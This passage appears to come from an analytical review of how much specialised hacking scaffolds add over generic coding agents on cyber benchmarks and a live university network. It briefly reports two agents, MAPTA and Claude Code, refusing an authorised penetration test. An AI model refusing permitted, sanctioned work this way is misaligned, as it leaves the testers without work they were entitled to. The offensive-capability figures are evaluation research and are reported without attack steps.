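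At first sight, the table clearly shows the advantage shrinking. In late 2025, depthfirst's system led the earlier evaluations by 25 points, with an odds ratio of 2.9. In May 2026, MDASH led Mythos Preview by about five points, with an odds ratio of 1.6.

However, the result depends on which model MDASH is compared with. Against Opus 4.6, which may be closer to the models inside MDASH, its lead is 22 points, almost as large as depthfirst's, and its odds ratio is 3.8, higher than depthfirst's. Neither comparison holds the model fixed, and depthfirst and MDASH are different systems, so the series can't show whether any particular scaffold lost its advantage.

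The series does show how quickly a scaffold's absolute score goes out of date. A system that led the field in late 2025 with 53% would have scored about 14 points below an off-the-shelf Opus 4.6 a few months later, unless its developers had changed the model.

### Where the ceiling begins

A scaffold can't add more than the generic agent leaves undone:

A(m) ≤ 1 − S(m, generic)

When models scored 28% on CyberGym, a perfect scaffold could have added 72 points. It could add only about 17 to Mythos Preview's 83.1% and about 14 to GPT-5.5-Cyber's 85.6%. A 25-point lead like depthfirst's has therefore been impossible for the strongest models since April 2026, and any decline in the point lead from then on is partly due to the 100% limit on scores.

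Scores this high also make it hard to tell models apart. Epoch AI, a research group, found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. The two models are 1.3 points apart on CyberGym, although Epoch AI judges Mythos Preview to be much better at developing exploits. Large differences between scaffolds can be obscured in the same way.

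CyberGym is not fully saturated. MDASH scores 91.0% to GPT-5.5-Cyber's 85.6%, so it fails over a third fewer tasks and solves some that GPT-5.5-Cyber does not. Still, depthfirst argues that the industry should move on from Level 1, the benchmark's default setting.

The shorter tasks used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) became too easy for the best models at about the same time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of self-contained hacking tasks that all models attempt in the same simple scaffold, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Six of the tasks take human experts at least eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and it always completed the sixth when AISI removed the token limit.

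On those six tasks, a specialised scaffold could not improve Mythos Preview's success rate. AISI says it keeps the limit and the simple scaffold partly because, without the limit, success rates are too high to measure progress. It also says that a stronger scaffold would raise scores overall, but has not published a comparison showing by how much. A tight token limit could favour a specialised scaffold that uses fewer tokens, so an advantage might remain visible with such a limit after it has disappeared from unlimited runs.

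### What happened on whole networks

AISI's simulated networks left models more room to improve in early 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten, and also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had solved before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

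*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* says that the agent in AISI's original evaluation could use up to 100 million tokens on an attempt. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so some of a specialised scaffold's apparent advantage might disappear if the generic agent could use more tokens.

A perfect scaffold could add at most 40 points to a model that already finishes The Last Ones six times in ten. With Sonnet 4, Incalmo added 85 points on the networks of Singer and colleagues. The two sets of networks differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, and they can't replace a rerun of Incalmo with a newer model. Even so, Incalmo probably wouldn't add 85 points to a 2026 frontier model on those earlier networks.

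AISI expected networks without defences to stop distinguishing between the best models, and by late 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra was succeeding in every run even on the better-defended Zero Energy. A public benchmark on which models still score far below the maximum would make it easier to measure A(m) again. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. It tests six models, all in general coding agents. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in Codex, found and exploited 16.1% of the web vulnerabilities and scored 31.7% on the company networks.

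The agents' failures on web applications suggest that a scaffold could help by finding more pages. The agents mostly stayed on the obvious ones. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six interactions away. When Liu and colleagues told the agents which addresses were vulnerable, success rates rose by as much as 22 points. Conventional web scanners use a crawler to find less obvious pages, so a scaffold with a good crawler might capture part of that gain, but not all of it, because a crawler doesn't identify which pages are vulnerable.

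On the internal networks, the agents spent many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. In one case they broke into a company wiki but didn't search it for the passwords they needed. That sounds like the planning trouble Deng and colleagues describe, although an instruction to search every captured system might fix this mistake. Liu and colleagues did not run a specialised scaffold, so there is no value of A(m) for the benchmark yet.

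Release date is an unreliable guide to which model is stronger, because a newer release can do worse. In *Cyber Model Arena*, a comparison run by the cloud security company Wiz, Claude Code solved 47.6% of the tasks with Opus 4.6 and 43.8% with the newer Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 did better on web security but worse in the other three categories. Someone who ranked these models by release date could mistake a change in what the model is good at for a change in the scaffold's advantage.

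### When the model and the scaffold change together

The original PentestGPT and its successors can now be compared across generations. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) ran the original with Kimi K2.5, a model with publicly available weights, and the current autonomous version with Claude Opus 4.8. With the original, a person typed in the commands but made no decisions.

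Both combinations solved the easiest of three practice machines every time. On the other two, named Bob and Tr0ll, the difference was total:

| Successful attempts on Bob and Tr0ll | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original PentestGPT | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| Autonomous PentestGPT | Not tested | 6 of 6 |

The old combination still completed about half of the steps before it got stuck. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't explain the improvement, because the model, the scaffold, the degree of autonomy and the memory system all changed at once. Published solutions to the machines may also have been in either model's training data.

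The two empty cells could hold almost any result. If Opus 4.8 would have solved both machines in the original PentestGPT, the new scaffold added nothing to the success rate. The same is true of the new model if Kimi K2.5 would have solved them in the autonomous version. If both are true, either upgrade would have been enough on its own. It is also possible that both upgrades were necessary.

In the study's one controlled test, Lovelace and colleagues added a memory that reminds the planner which parts of the target it has already examined. The memory made no difference to success in the autonomous version, because Opus 4.8 never repeated its earlier exploration. In the original version, it brought no benefit on the easiest machine and nearly tripled the model's reasoning time per cycle, from 99 to 287 seconds. PentestGPT v2's memory component, however, had raised its XBOW score by eight points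 with GPT-5.2, so the benefit of memory varies across agents and targets. The three machines in this study were probably too easy for memory to help.

The autonomous version had more trouble on Enigma, a harder machine with a longer chain of steps. Claude Opus 5 used all 60 of its allowed decisions in each of the three runs without gaining a foothold. It retained its findings, but it kept dividing the same two exposed services into ever smaller things to examine, and in two of the runs the final record contained no attempt at an exploit.

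This could be a weakness in the model's planning, as Lovelace and colleagues suspect, but the scaffold may have encouraged it. The planner can add only one task at a time and receives only part of the run's history. The researchers had already fixed two other faults that got in the model's way. One was a rule meant to block requests to read the flag, which also rejected a task containing the words "do not read the flag". In a generic agent, Opus 5 would have faced none of these restrictions, though it might have failed on Enigma for other reasons.

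As a next step, Lovelace and colleagues propose running several models through the autonomous version. That would fill the bottom row of the table and isolate the effect of the model. To find out whether the newer scaffold's lead over the original shrinks with better models, they would have to fill the top row too, and subtract the lead with Kimi K2.5 from the lead with Opus 4.8:

[S(Opus, new) − S(Opus, old)] − [S(Kimi, new) − S(Kimi, old)]

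A negative result would mean the lead had shrunk. Even then, both rows would contain specialised scaffolds, so measuring A(m) would require a third row with each model in a generic agent.

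## How specialised and generic agents compare on the same tasks

Several studies compare specialised agents with a generic one. Most use only one or two models, so they can't show how the specialised agents' advantage changes between model generations, but they give the best estimates of its size.

### Thirteen specialised scaffolds and two coding agents

In the largest comparison, Peng and colleagues tested 13 open-source hacking scaffolds and two generic coding agents on 22 challenges from the XBOW benchmark. All 15 systems used the same model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2. The coding agents, Claude Code and Kimi CLI, each had a short prompt and a terminal.

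Every system attempted every challenge twice. A captured flag earned two points on an easy challenge, three on a medium one and five on a hard one, and a perfect score was 130. The last column converts the points back into flags.

| System | Easy (max. 36) | Medium (max. 54) | Hard (max. 40) | Total (max. 130) | Flags (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 36 | 42 | 10 | 88 | 34 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | 26 | 42 | 15 | 83 | 30 |
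| XBow-Competition | 34 | 33 | 10 | 77 | 30 |
| SickHackShark | 28 | 39 | 10 | 77 | 29 |
| Kimi CLI (generic) | 34 | 33 | 5 | 72 | 29 |
| Claude Code (generic) | 28 | 36 | 5 | 69 | 27 |
| Tinyctfer | 34 | 24 | 10 | 68 | 27 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 28 | 27 | 0 | 55 | 23 |
| newmapta | 30 | 24 | 0 | 54 | 23 |
| H-Pentest | 24 | 24 | 0 | 48 | 20 |
| Cruiser | 18 | 24 | 0 | 42 | 17 |
| CHYing | 22 | 18 | 0 | 40 | 17 |
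| sub-agent-autopt | 18 | 9 | 5 | 32 | 13 |
| VulnBot | 18 | 9 | 0 | 27 | 12 |
| PentestGPT (community version) | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 9 |

Both coding agents beat nine of the 13 specialised scaffolds and lost to four, so whether A(m) is positive depends on which specialised scaffold is used in the comparison. The best one scored 16 points higher than Kimi CLI, while the median one, at 54, scored 18 points lower.

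The leads at the top are also smaller than they look. LuaN1aoAgent captured only one more flag than Kimi CLI, but scored 11 points more because its flags came from harder challenges. CTFSOLVER captured five more flags than Kimi CLI, which is a more convincing lead, but its result was the best of 13 noisy ones and was probably due in part to luck.

Two of the specialised scaffolds run on top of the same coding agents that served as baselines, so the effect of their security layers is unusually easy to isolate. With this model, those layers added almost nothing. XBow-Competition adds a security prompt and a library of skills to Kimi CLI. The two tied on easy and medium challenges, and the whole five-point difference comes from one extra flag on a hard challenge. Tinyctfer, which runs on Claude Code, captured as many flags as Claude Code alone.

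Tinyctfer's layer sometimes hindered the model. It made the model write a Python script to test each idea, while plain Claude Code could send a web request with a single command and read the reply. On one challenge, Tinyctfer recorded only that an attempt had been "BLOCKED", while Claude Code kept the server's full response, which showed what had triggered the filter.

### What the extra parts contributed

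Peng and colleagues then removed the knowledge base from the six scaffolds that had one.

| Scaffold | Score with knowledge base | Score without | Change in flags after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 | −2 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | 83 | 90 | +2 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 | 71 | −2 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 | +2 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 | 0 |
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 | +7 |

They conclude that knowledge bases often do harm. Four of the six scores did rise, but only Cruiser's changed by more than two flags, and the gains and losses of the other five cancel out. It is safer to conclude that most of these knowledge bases made no measurable difference.

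Cruiser's knowledge base hurt the agent's performance. It contained example passwords, and the agent kept trying variations on them, so it often got stuck at the login page. Without the examples, the agent worked out the right credentials by itself.

The other agents mostly made little use of their knowledge bases. LuaN1aoAgent consulted its own in only half of its runs, and usually just once. CTFSOLVER automatically tries its stored exploits on every page it finds, rather than leaving the choice to the model. One of those exploits matched a known flaw in the Apache web server that an easy challenge was based on. CTFSOLVER solved that challenge in both runs with its knowledge base and in neither run without it. The other 14 systems solved it in six of 28 attempts, and most of their failures came after they had correctly identified the flaw.

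That is a clear benefit, although a stored exploit for the exact flaw being tested is close to a hint. Stronger models also solved the challenge fairly reliably inside XBow-Competition.

More tools didn't help much either. CyberStrikeAI scored 55 with 30 tools and 58 with 115, a difference of one flag. On one challenge, the larger version never used the tool designed for that type of flaw. With fewer tools, the model wrote more of its own code.

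Memory mattered more, often because the specialised scaffolds handled it badly. H-Pentest started summarising its transcript at 6,400 tokens, before the agent had followed up its early clues. CHYing kept only the last ten messages. Claude Code and Kimi CLI come with transcript management that their makers developed for general use, so a small team building an agent from scratch can easily end up with something worse.

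A well-designed memory seemed to help on the hardest work. LuaN1aoAgent, which keeps a graph of the facts it has established and how they connect, had the highest score on hard challenges. One medium challenge required the agent to combine two flaws, and only five of 30 attempts succeeded. LuaN1aoAgent and SickHackShark, which also records its discoveries explicitly, each succeeded once, but so did each of the two coding agents. When Peng and colleagues switched three simple single-agent scaffolds to Claude Opus 4.6, all three solved the challenge consistently without any special memory.

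The researchers also ran the two scaffolds CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition with other models:

| Model | CTFSOLVER | XBow-Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner-v3.2 | 91 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2 | 88 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 55 |

A fixed rule in a scaffold can suit one model and handicap another. CTFSOLVER won with four of the five models but lost with Gemini. It allows each of its agents only 30 rounds, and Gemini often ran out when it was close to a solution. XBow-Competition treats any turn without a tool call as the end of the task, so GPT-5.2 often stopped after about 20 of the 100 rounds allowed.

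Unfortunately, the plain coding agents ran only on DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2. Kimi CLI with Opus 4.6 would have been the obvious comparison for XBow-Competition's 99.

### Choosing the generic agent

Generic agents also differ from one another. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran three general coding agents twice on all 104 XBOW challenges. Each agent used GPT-5, with a limit of $0.75 per challenge. They planted a new random flag before each attempt so that a model could not succeed by remembering an old one.

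| Agent | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once | Solved both times | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |

A specialised scaffold that solved 64 challenges with GPT-5 would beat OpenCode and Pi but lose to Codex. Someone could therefore make a scaffold look useful by choosing a weaker baseline.

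Codex costs more per pass than OpenCode, and its lead shrinks from 13 challenges to three when the two have similar budgets. Two passes with OpenCode cost about $24 and solved 67 challenges at least once, while a single pass with Codex cost about $28 and solved 70.

A single score is also noisy. Codex solved 70 challenges in each of two passes, but it solved 11 only in the first and another 11 only in the second. More than a fifth of the outcomes changed even though the agent was the same.

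The five older hacking scaffolds that Deng and colleagues tested with GPT-5 scored 40% to 49% in their best of three runs, while Codex solved 67% in each pass. If the two experiments are comparable, Codex outperformed those scaffolds by 18 to 27 percentage points. Dhakal and colleagues had repaired some of the benchmark, which might explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

The specialised scaffolds did clearly worse than the generic agents, which gives some support to Sutton's claim that built-in human knowledge does harm. But that knowledge may not have caused the gap, because these scaffolds also handled transcripts and executed commands poorly. VulnBot, for example, could hang when a program prompted for a yes-or-no answer. A modern scaffold with the same expertise and better engineering might have done much better.

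Dhakal and colleagues also tested the simplest form of specialisation, a prompt with security advice. Neither of their two versions beat Codex's default prompt. They then compared Codex with the published results of two more recent specialised scaffolds, PentestGPT v2 and MAPTA, which has a coordinator, a sandbox agent and a validator. They concluded that such designs can still measurably improve performance and may be more cost-efficient.

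The researchers add that repeated runs of a plain agent can match or exceed some of the published scores, if a challenge counts as solved when any run succeeds. This is useful to a buyer, but the comparison is only equal if the specialised scaffold gets the same number of attempts. They also didn't rerun either scaffold themselves, so differences in set-up may have affected the gap.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

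Retries matter because a scaffold can help an agent succeed more consistently without enabling it to solve any new tasks. Bouchari and colleagues measured this on 30 XBOW challenges that they had first solved by hand, covering 14 classes of vulnerability.

The study's three agents all run on GPT-5. The simplest, the Executor, is close to a generic agent. It is a single loop with a shell, a Python tool and a short prompt. The next version adds an Evaluator, which rates the reasoning behind each action before it runs and can send the action back for another try up to three times. The fullest version also has a Planner, which uses the results of an initial exploration to write an attack plan for the other two.

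Each of these agents attempted every challenge three times. Claude Code, with the stronger Opus 4.5, attempted each one once because of usage limits.

| Agent | Solved at least once | Solved in all three runs | Average per run | Cost per attempt | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 19 | 12 | 15.0 | $0.90 | 337 s |
| Executor and Evaluator | 19 | 14 | 16.7 | $0.64 | 799 s |
| Planner, Executor and Evaluator | 19 | 16 | 17.7 | $0.59 | 926 s |
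| Claude Code (one run) | 19 | not tested | 19.0 | $1.26 | 285 s |

All four agents have a reported score of 19 challenges, but Claude Code's came from one run and the others' from the best of three. The GPT-5 agents averaged 15 to 17.7 per run, so Claude Code was ahead by one to four challenges, and with three attempts it might have solved more than 19 at least once. Some of that lead may come from Opus 4.5 rather than the scaffold, so the comparison doesn't show whether Claude Code is a better scaffold than the Planner design.

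The three GPT-5 agents do share a model, but the benefit of adding the Planner and Evaluator depends on how success is measured. Adding them brought no gain if a task counts as solved after at least one success in three runs. It raised the average success rate by 9 percentage points (from 50% to 59%) and the share of tasks solved in all three runs by 13 points (from 40% to 53%).

The average is the best guide for someone who will run the agent once. For someone who can run it three times and recognise a success, the designs are equally capable, but the full design is cheaper. Three runs cost $1.77 per challenge with the full design and $2.70 with the Executor, for the same 19 solutions.

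Most of the saving came from failed runs, since successful runs took about 11 steps in every design. In failed runs, the Executor often wandered until it reached the 50-step limit. In one case, it searched the site's image files for a flag after it had already found a way past the filter. The full design followed its plan and stopped after about 40 steps on average.

Stopping early did not reduce the number of challenges solved here, since the full design still solved 19. It could on harder targets, as PentestGPT v2's rule for abandoning branches may have done on the unfamiliar protocol. The full design also took nearly three times as long per attempt as the Executor alone, because the Planner and Evaluator run even on trivial challenges.

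All the agents failed on much the same kinds of task. The Planner identified the flaw in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the other two agents turned 19 of those into a working attack. Neither the specialised designs nor Claude Code identified the flaw in the other seven challenges. Identifying the flaw was therefore a bigger obstacle than exploiting it, and these planning components did not remove that obstacle.

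The agents recognised every cross-site scripting flaw, in which an attacker gets a web page to run a script, but couldn't trigger any because they had no browser. A browser would help a generic agent just as much. The three GPT-5 designs couldn't exploit race conditions, which require several requests at nearly the same moment, because they act one step at a time. Claude Code could have started parallel agents but never recognised the need to. One sentence about this in a playbook might help.

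### More agents or more attempts

CTFSOLVER, which did best of the 13 scaffolds, runs several agents at once on different suspected flaws and stops them all when one succeeds. Peng and colleagues describe this as closer to several independent single agents than to a team. If parallel attempts explain CTFSOLVER's lead, a plain agent with the same number of attempts might do just as well.

*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested the value of teamwork more directly. It compared five arrangements of agents, using three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2) on 20 small vulnerable targets, 10 of them web services and 10 compiled programs. Each combination ran once with the source code and once without, for a total of 600 runs. The prompts, tools and budget per run stayed the same. A detection counted as confirmed only if the agent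 named the right type of flaw and a separate program verified the attack.

| Arrangement | Suspected flaws it tests | Confirmed detections | Cost per confirmed finding | Median time to a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner with specialists | Only the top suspicion | 36.7% | $0.115 | 111 s |
| Three agents that vote | The winner and one fallback | 45.8% | $0.212 | 98 s |
| Planner with two branches | One from each branch | 51.7% | $0.155 | 169 s |
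| Single agent | Its whole list, until one works | 50.8% | $0.058 | 53 s |
| Three independent agents | Three whole lists | 64.2% | $0.143 | 112 s |

The best arrangement ran three copies of the single agent separately and kept the best result. The central planner, which most resembles an elaborate hacking scaffold, did worst.

David and Gervais present this as a comparison of ways to coordinate agents, but the arrangements also differ in how many suspected vulnerabilities they test, and the detection rate closely follows that number. A central planner that could go on to test its second and third choices might have matched the single agent, so the result is stronger evidence against committing early to one idea than against planners in general.

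The three copies helped more when the task was harder. Without source code, they beat the single agent by 20 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 33). With source code, their lead was about 7 points, and the interval reached down to zero.

If each copy had the same 50.8% chance on every target, at least one of three would succeed 88% of the time, by the formula for repeated runs. The actual figure was only 64.2% because the targets varied widely in difficulty. Without source code, every combination of model and arrangement solved the same two web targets and failed on the same seven of the ten compiled programs, so extra attempts could only help on the remaining targets.

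This makes additional findings more expensive. In 120 runs, the single agent made 61 confirmed findings for about $3.50, and the three copies made 77 for about $11. Each of the 16 extra findings therefore cost about $0.47, which is eight times the single agent's average but still very little for a serious flaw in real software.

None of the five arrangements is a generic coding agent, so the study doesn't measure A(m). The targets were also only 15 to 44 lines of code each. Scaffolds are useful on a large codebase or network mainly because they keep track of the work, and that was hardly needed here.

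### A live university network

BountyBench, a 2025 benchmark, was an early step towards more realistic tests. Its agents detect, exploit and patch flaws in complex software, and their results are valued in dollars. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere then went further, testing ARTEMIS, several other agents and ten paid professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. They had permission, and a team member watched the agents throughout and could stop them at any time.

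ARTEMIS has a supervisor that keeps a task list and notes, and starts sub-agents with instructions written for each job. A validator tries to reproduce every finding before ARTEMIS submits it. The sub-agents are modified copies of Codex, so comparing ARTEMIS with Codex shows roughly what the supervisor and validator add.

Each valid finding earned points for severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one, plus points for difficulty. With D for how hard the flaw was to detect and E for how hard it was to exploit, the difficulty points were

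D + E if the tester exploited the flaw, or D − 0.2 E if the tester only verified it

Five of the agents ran on GPT-5:

| Agent on GPT-5 | Valid findings | Severity points | Difficulty points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | 4 of 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |
| Incalmo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MAPTA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With this model, ARTEMIS beat five of the ten professionals and Codex beat two. Most of ARTEMIS's lead over Codex came from points for difficulty. Codex's four valid findings were nearly as serious in total as ARTEMIS's, but they took less skill to find and exploit.

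The other two specialised scaffolds found nothing. Incalmo stalled early because its fixed graph of tasks did not suit the network, and MAPTA refused the task. As with the 13 scaffolds on XBOW, a good specialised design beat the generic agents, while other specialised designs did worse than the generic agents.

The same researchers also ran ARTEMIS on Cybench, a set of 37 short competition challenges. It solved 18 (48.6%) with GPT-5, and CyAgent, the simple agent they used for comparison, solved 17 (45.9%). The researchers attribute the difference to chance. They had not expected a large gain on such tasks, because ARTEMIS is meant to improve planning and execution in complex environments and adds no security knowledge.

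The same scaffold scored 1.06 times as much as CyAgent on short challenges and 2.7 times as much on the live network. The two scores use different scales, and the network score has no maximum, but the difference between the ratios is large enough to suggest that a scaffold matters more in long, open-ended work.

The size of the difference is hard to judge because Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS was scored on ten hours of work. In ten hours, a simple script could have restarted Codex about 30 times, each time giving it a list of what it had already reported.

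ARTEMIS has a more sophisticated version of the same feature. When the supervisor signals that it is finished, the scaffold summarises the session, clears the transcript and starts another session. If this feature accounts for most of the lead, the advantage is real but easy to copy.

A second version of ARTEMIS did much better. It rotated several models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, as supervisor and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. It made nine valid findings, scored 95.2 and came second overall, ahead of nine professionals. No generic agent ran with the same mix of models. The closest, CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 alone, scored 23.6.

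Claude Code also used Sonnet 4, but it refused the task and scored zero. ARTEMIS had no refusals with the same model. A score that counts refusals as failures depends on whether the agent attempts the task as well as on its skill, so Claude Code's zero doesn't show how well it can test a network.

The published results also appear to come from one run per configuration, and chance matters a lot when a single critical finding is worth at least eight points. An appendix mentions a "v2 scaffold" that the team designed after studying how one of the best human testers had worked on this network. If that version produced the scores, ARTEMIS had help that the generic agents lacked.

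The researchers then tested whether ARTEMIS could find four flaws that people had found but it had missed. Given hints of varying strength, it found each one at least once. They conclude that ARTEMIS had trouble noticing flaws, not exploiting them, which matches what Bouchari and colleagues saw in their Planner.

One of the four reflects the same lack of a browser as in the web challenges. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control page, but ARTEMIS, which could not operate a graphical interface, reported only minor problems with that page. In another case, using the command line helped ARTEMIS break into an old server whose encryption was so outdated that the testers' browsers refused to load its page.

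### The advantage by task and by measure

The pairs below each use a single model for both agents. Times are averages for successful attempts on easy challenges.

| Tasks | Specialised agent and simpler agent | Success | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short web challenges | XBow-Competition and Kimi CLI | 30 and 29 flags in 44 attempts | 506 s and 321 s |
| Short web challenges | CTFSOLVER and Kimi CLI | 34 and 29 flags in 44 attempts | 141 s and 321 s |
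| Short web challenges | Planner design and Executor | 53 and 45 successes in 90 attempts | $1.00 and $1.80 per success |
| Competition challenges | ARTEMIS and CyAgent | 48.6% and 45.9% | Not reported |
| Live network | ARTEMIS and Codex | 53.2 and 38.6 points | 10 hours and under 20 minutes |

Specialised scaffolds solve few short challenges that a good generic agent cannot solve at all. The better designs seem to make each attempt more likely to succeed, but the evidence is a handful of comparisons with a few dozen tasks each. The advantage looks large only on the live network, which is also where the agents' working time differed most.

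Specialised agents can be faster or slower than generic ones. CTFSOLVER was more than twice as fast as Kimi CLI because its agents worked in parallel. LuaN1aoAgent, which came second in the same ranking, took nearly an hour for each easy task it solved, eight times as long as Claude Code. A scaffold saves money if it stops hopeless attempts early, but wastes money if its agents repeat one another's work.

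Reliability probably matters more on a real network, where there is no flag to confirm which attempt succeeded. Three runs may produce three different lists of suspected flaws, and someone has to check them all. A validator doesn't fully solve this problem. ARTEMIS has one, but with GPT-5, five of the 11 findings it submitted were duplicates or wrong. In one of them, it had mistaken a redirect to the login page for a successful login.

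## Whether human engineering disappears or moves into models and products

Many of the generic agents in these comparisons were commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex, which people also designed. A security scaffold's narrow lead over one of them therefore doesn't show that human design has stopped mattering. The agent's maker may also have trained the model on security work or taught it to operate inside that particular agent.

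A(m) falls whenever the generic agent catches up, whatever the cause. The model may have learned a skill from general training, its developer may have trained that skill deliberately, or engineers may have added a feature to the product around the model. In the last two cases, the human engineering still exists but counts as part of the baseline.

### Security training

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company directly trained to find software vulnerabilities. It scored 77.6% on OpenAI's CTF challenges, up from 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The security training may not explain this gain, because the score on Terminal-Bench, a general test of command-line skills, rose even more, from 64.0% to 77.3%.

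OpenAI also makes security versions of its models. OpenAI said it trained the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer security requests and did not intend a large gain in capability. By June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*. The Hacker News (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it trained the successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, both to refuse less and to improve at skills such as finding unknown flaws. Higher scores from these models may therefore come partly from fewer refusals.

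*XekRung Technical Report* (2026) describes a security model that Alibaba's security team put through extra pre-training, fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, using security data that the team's own pipelines generated. Those pipelines supply knowledge much as a scaffold's knowledge base does, but the knowledge ends up in the model's weights.

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is the main counterexample, since Carlini and colleagues describe its hacking skill as a by-product of general progress. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that explicit reinforcement learning was responsible instead, though Anthropic is in a much better position to know. The two accounts may also differ less than they seem to, because reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks could teach a model a lot about how programs break, even if nobody called it security training.

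Developers can also train hacking skill out of a model. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the cyber capabilities of Opus 4.7. This may be one reason Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6 in Wiz's comparison, although the newer model also came with safeguards that block some security requests. If a developer removes knowledge that a security scaffold can supply, the scaffold's advantage could grow from one release to the next.

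### Training inside a scaffold

Some developers train a model in the same scaffold that customers will use, so that it learns the scaffold's tools and formats. Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026) describes training a small coding model this way in the GitHub Copilot scaffold. The last training stage was reinforcement learning in more than 150,000 task environments. Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash Model Card* describes the same approach for the next version. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on tasks meant to make it work better in Codex, and its *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) recommends the model only for coding in Codex or similar environments.

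So giving every model the same scaffold doesn't necessarily make a test neutral. In Microsoft's tests, which ran both models in the Copilot scaffold, MAI-Code-1-Flash solved 51.2% of SWE-Bench Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 35.2%. Presumably only Microsoft's model had trained in that scaffold, so familiarity could explain some of the 16-point gap. Hacking comparisons can have the same problem. If a model trained for Codex does better in Codex than in a security scaffold, the cause might be an unfamiliar tool format rather than a flaw in the security design.

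Engineers also adapt scaffolds to models. OpenAI's team used Codex to help tune the Codex scaffold for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* advises users to re-tune their prompts and scaffolds for that model. If nobody has updated a research scaffold for three model generations, part of its decline may be due to neglect. A test with a fixed scaffold can't show whether a regularly updated one would also lose its advantage.

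### A model made for one scaffold

Microsoft has taken this furthest with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a security model that it offers only inside MDASH. The model has 137 billion parameters but uses only 5 billion at a time, so running it takes little compute. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) calls it "co-designed" with MDASH.

The training tasks resemble MDASH's stages. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) lists preparing repositories, scanning for vulnerabilities, proving that flaws are real, and patching them. Microsoft also trained the model by reinforcement learning in environments where it could run real code. Microsoft explains that general datasets contain few examples of such work. The division of labour that security experts built into the scaffold therefore now shapes what the model learns.

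According to Microsoft, replacing 80% of the models in MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash raised the system's CyberGym score from 88.4% to 95.95%. In *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, Suleyman and Gallot (2026) write that the new model can handle up to 90% of the tasks and leaves the hardest 10% to GPT-5.4. They say this combination costs half as much as the previous best one.

The saving is plausible, but the gain in score is doubtful. Microsoft's engineers had already reached 96.5% by rebuilding the pipeline with its old models. That score and the 95.95% both count any crash, so if the new model ran in the rebuilt pipeline, it didn't improve the score.

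In a later clarification, Suleyman and Gallot gave three scores for the new combination:

| What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|
| Any crash, even from a different flaw | 96% |
| At least one of several submitted inputs triggers a known flaw | 90.4% |
| The single input that the system finally chooses triggers a known flaw | 86.3% |

The choice of rule changes the score by almost ten points, more than the 7.5 points that Microsoft attributes to the new model.

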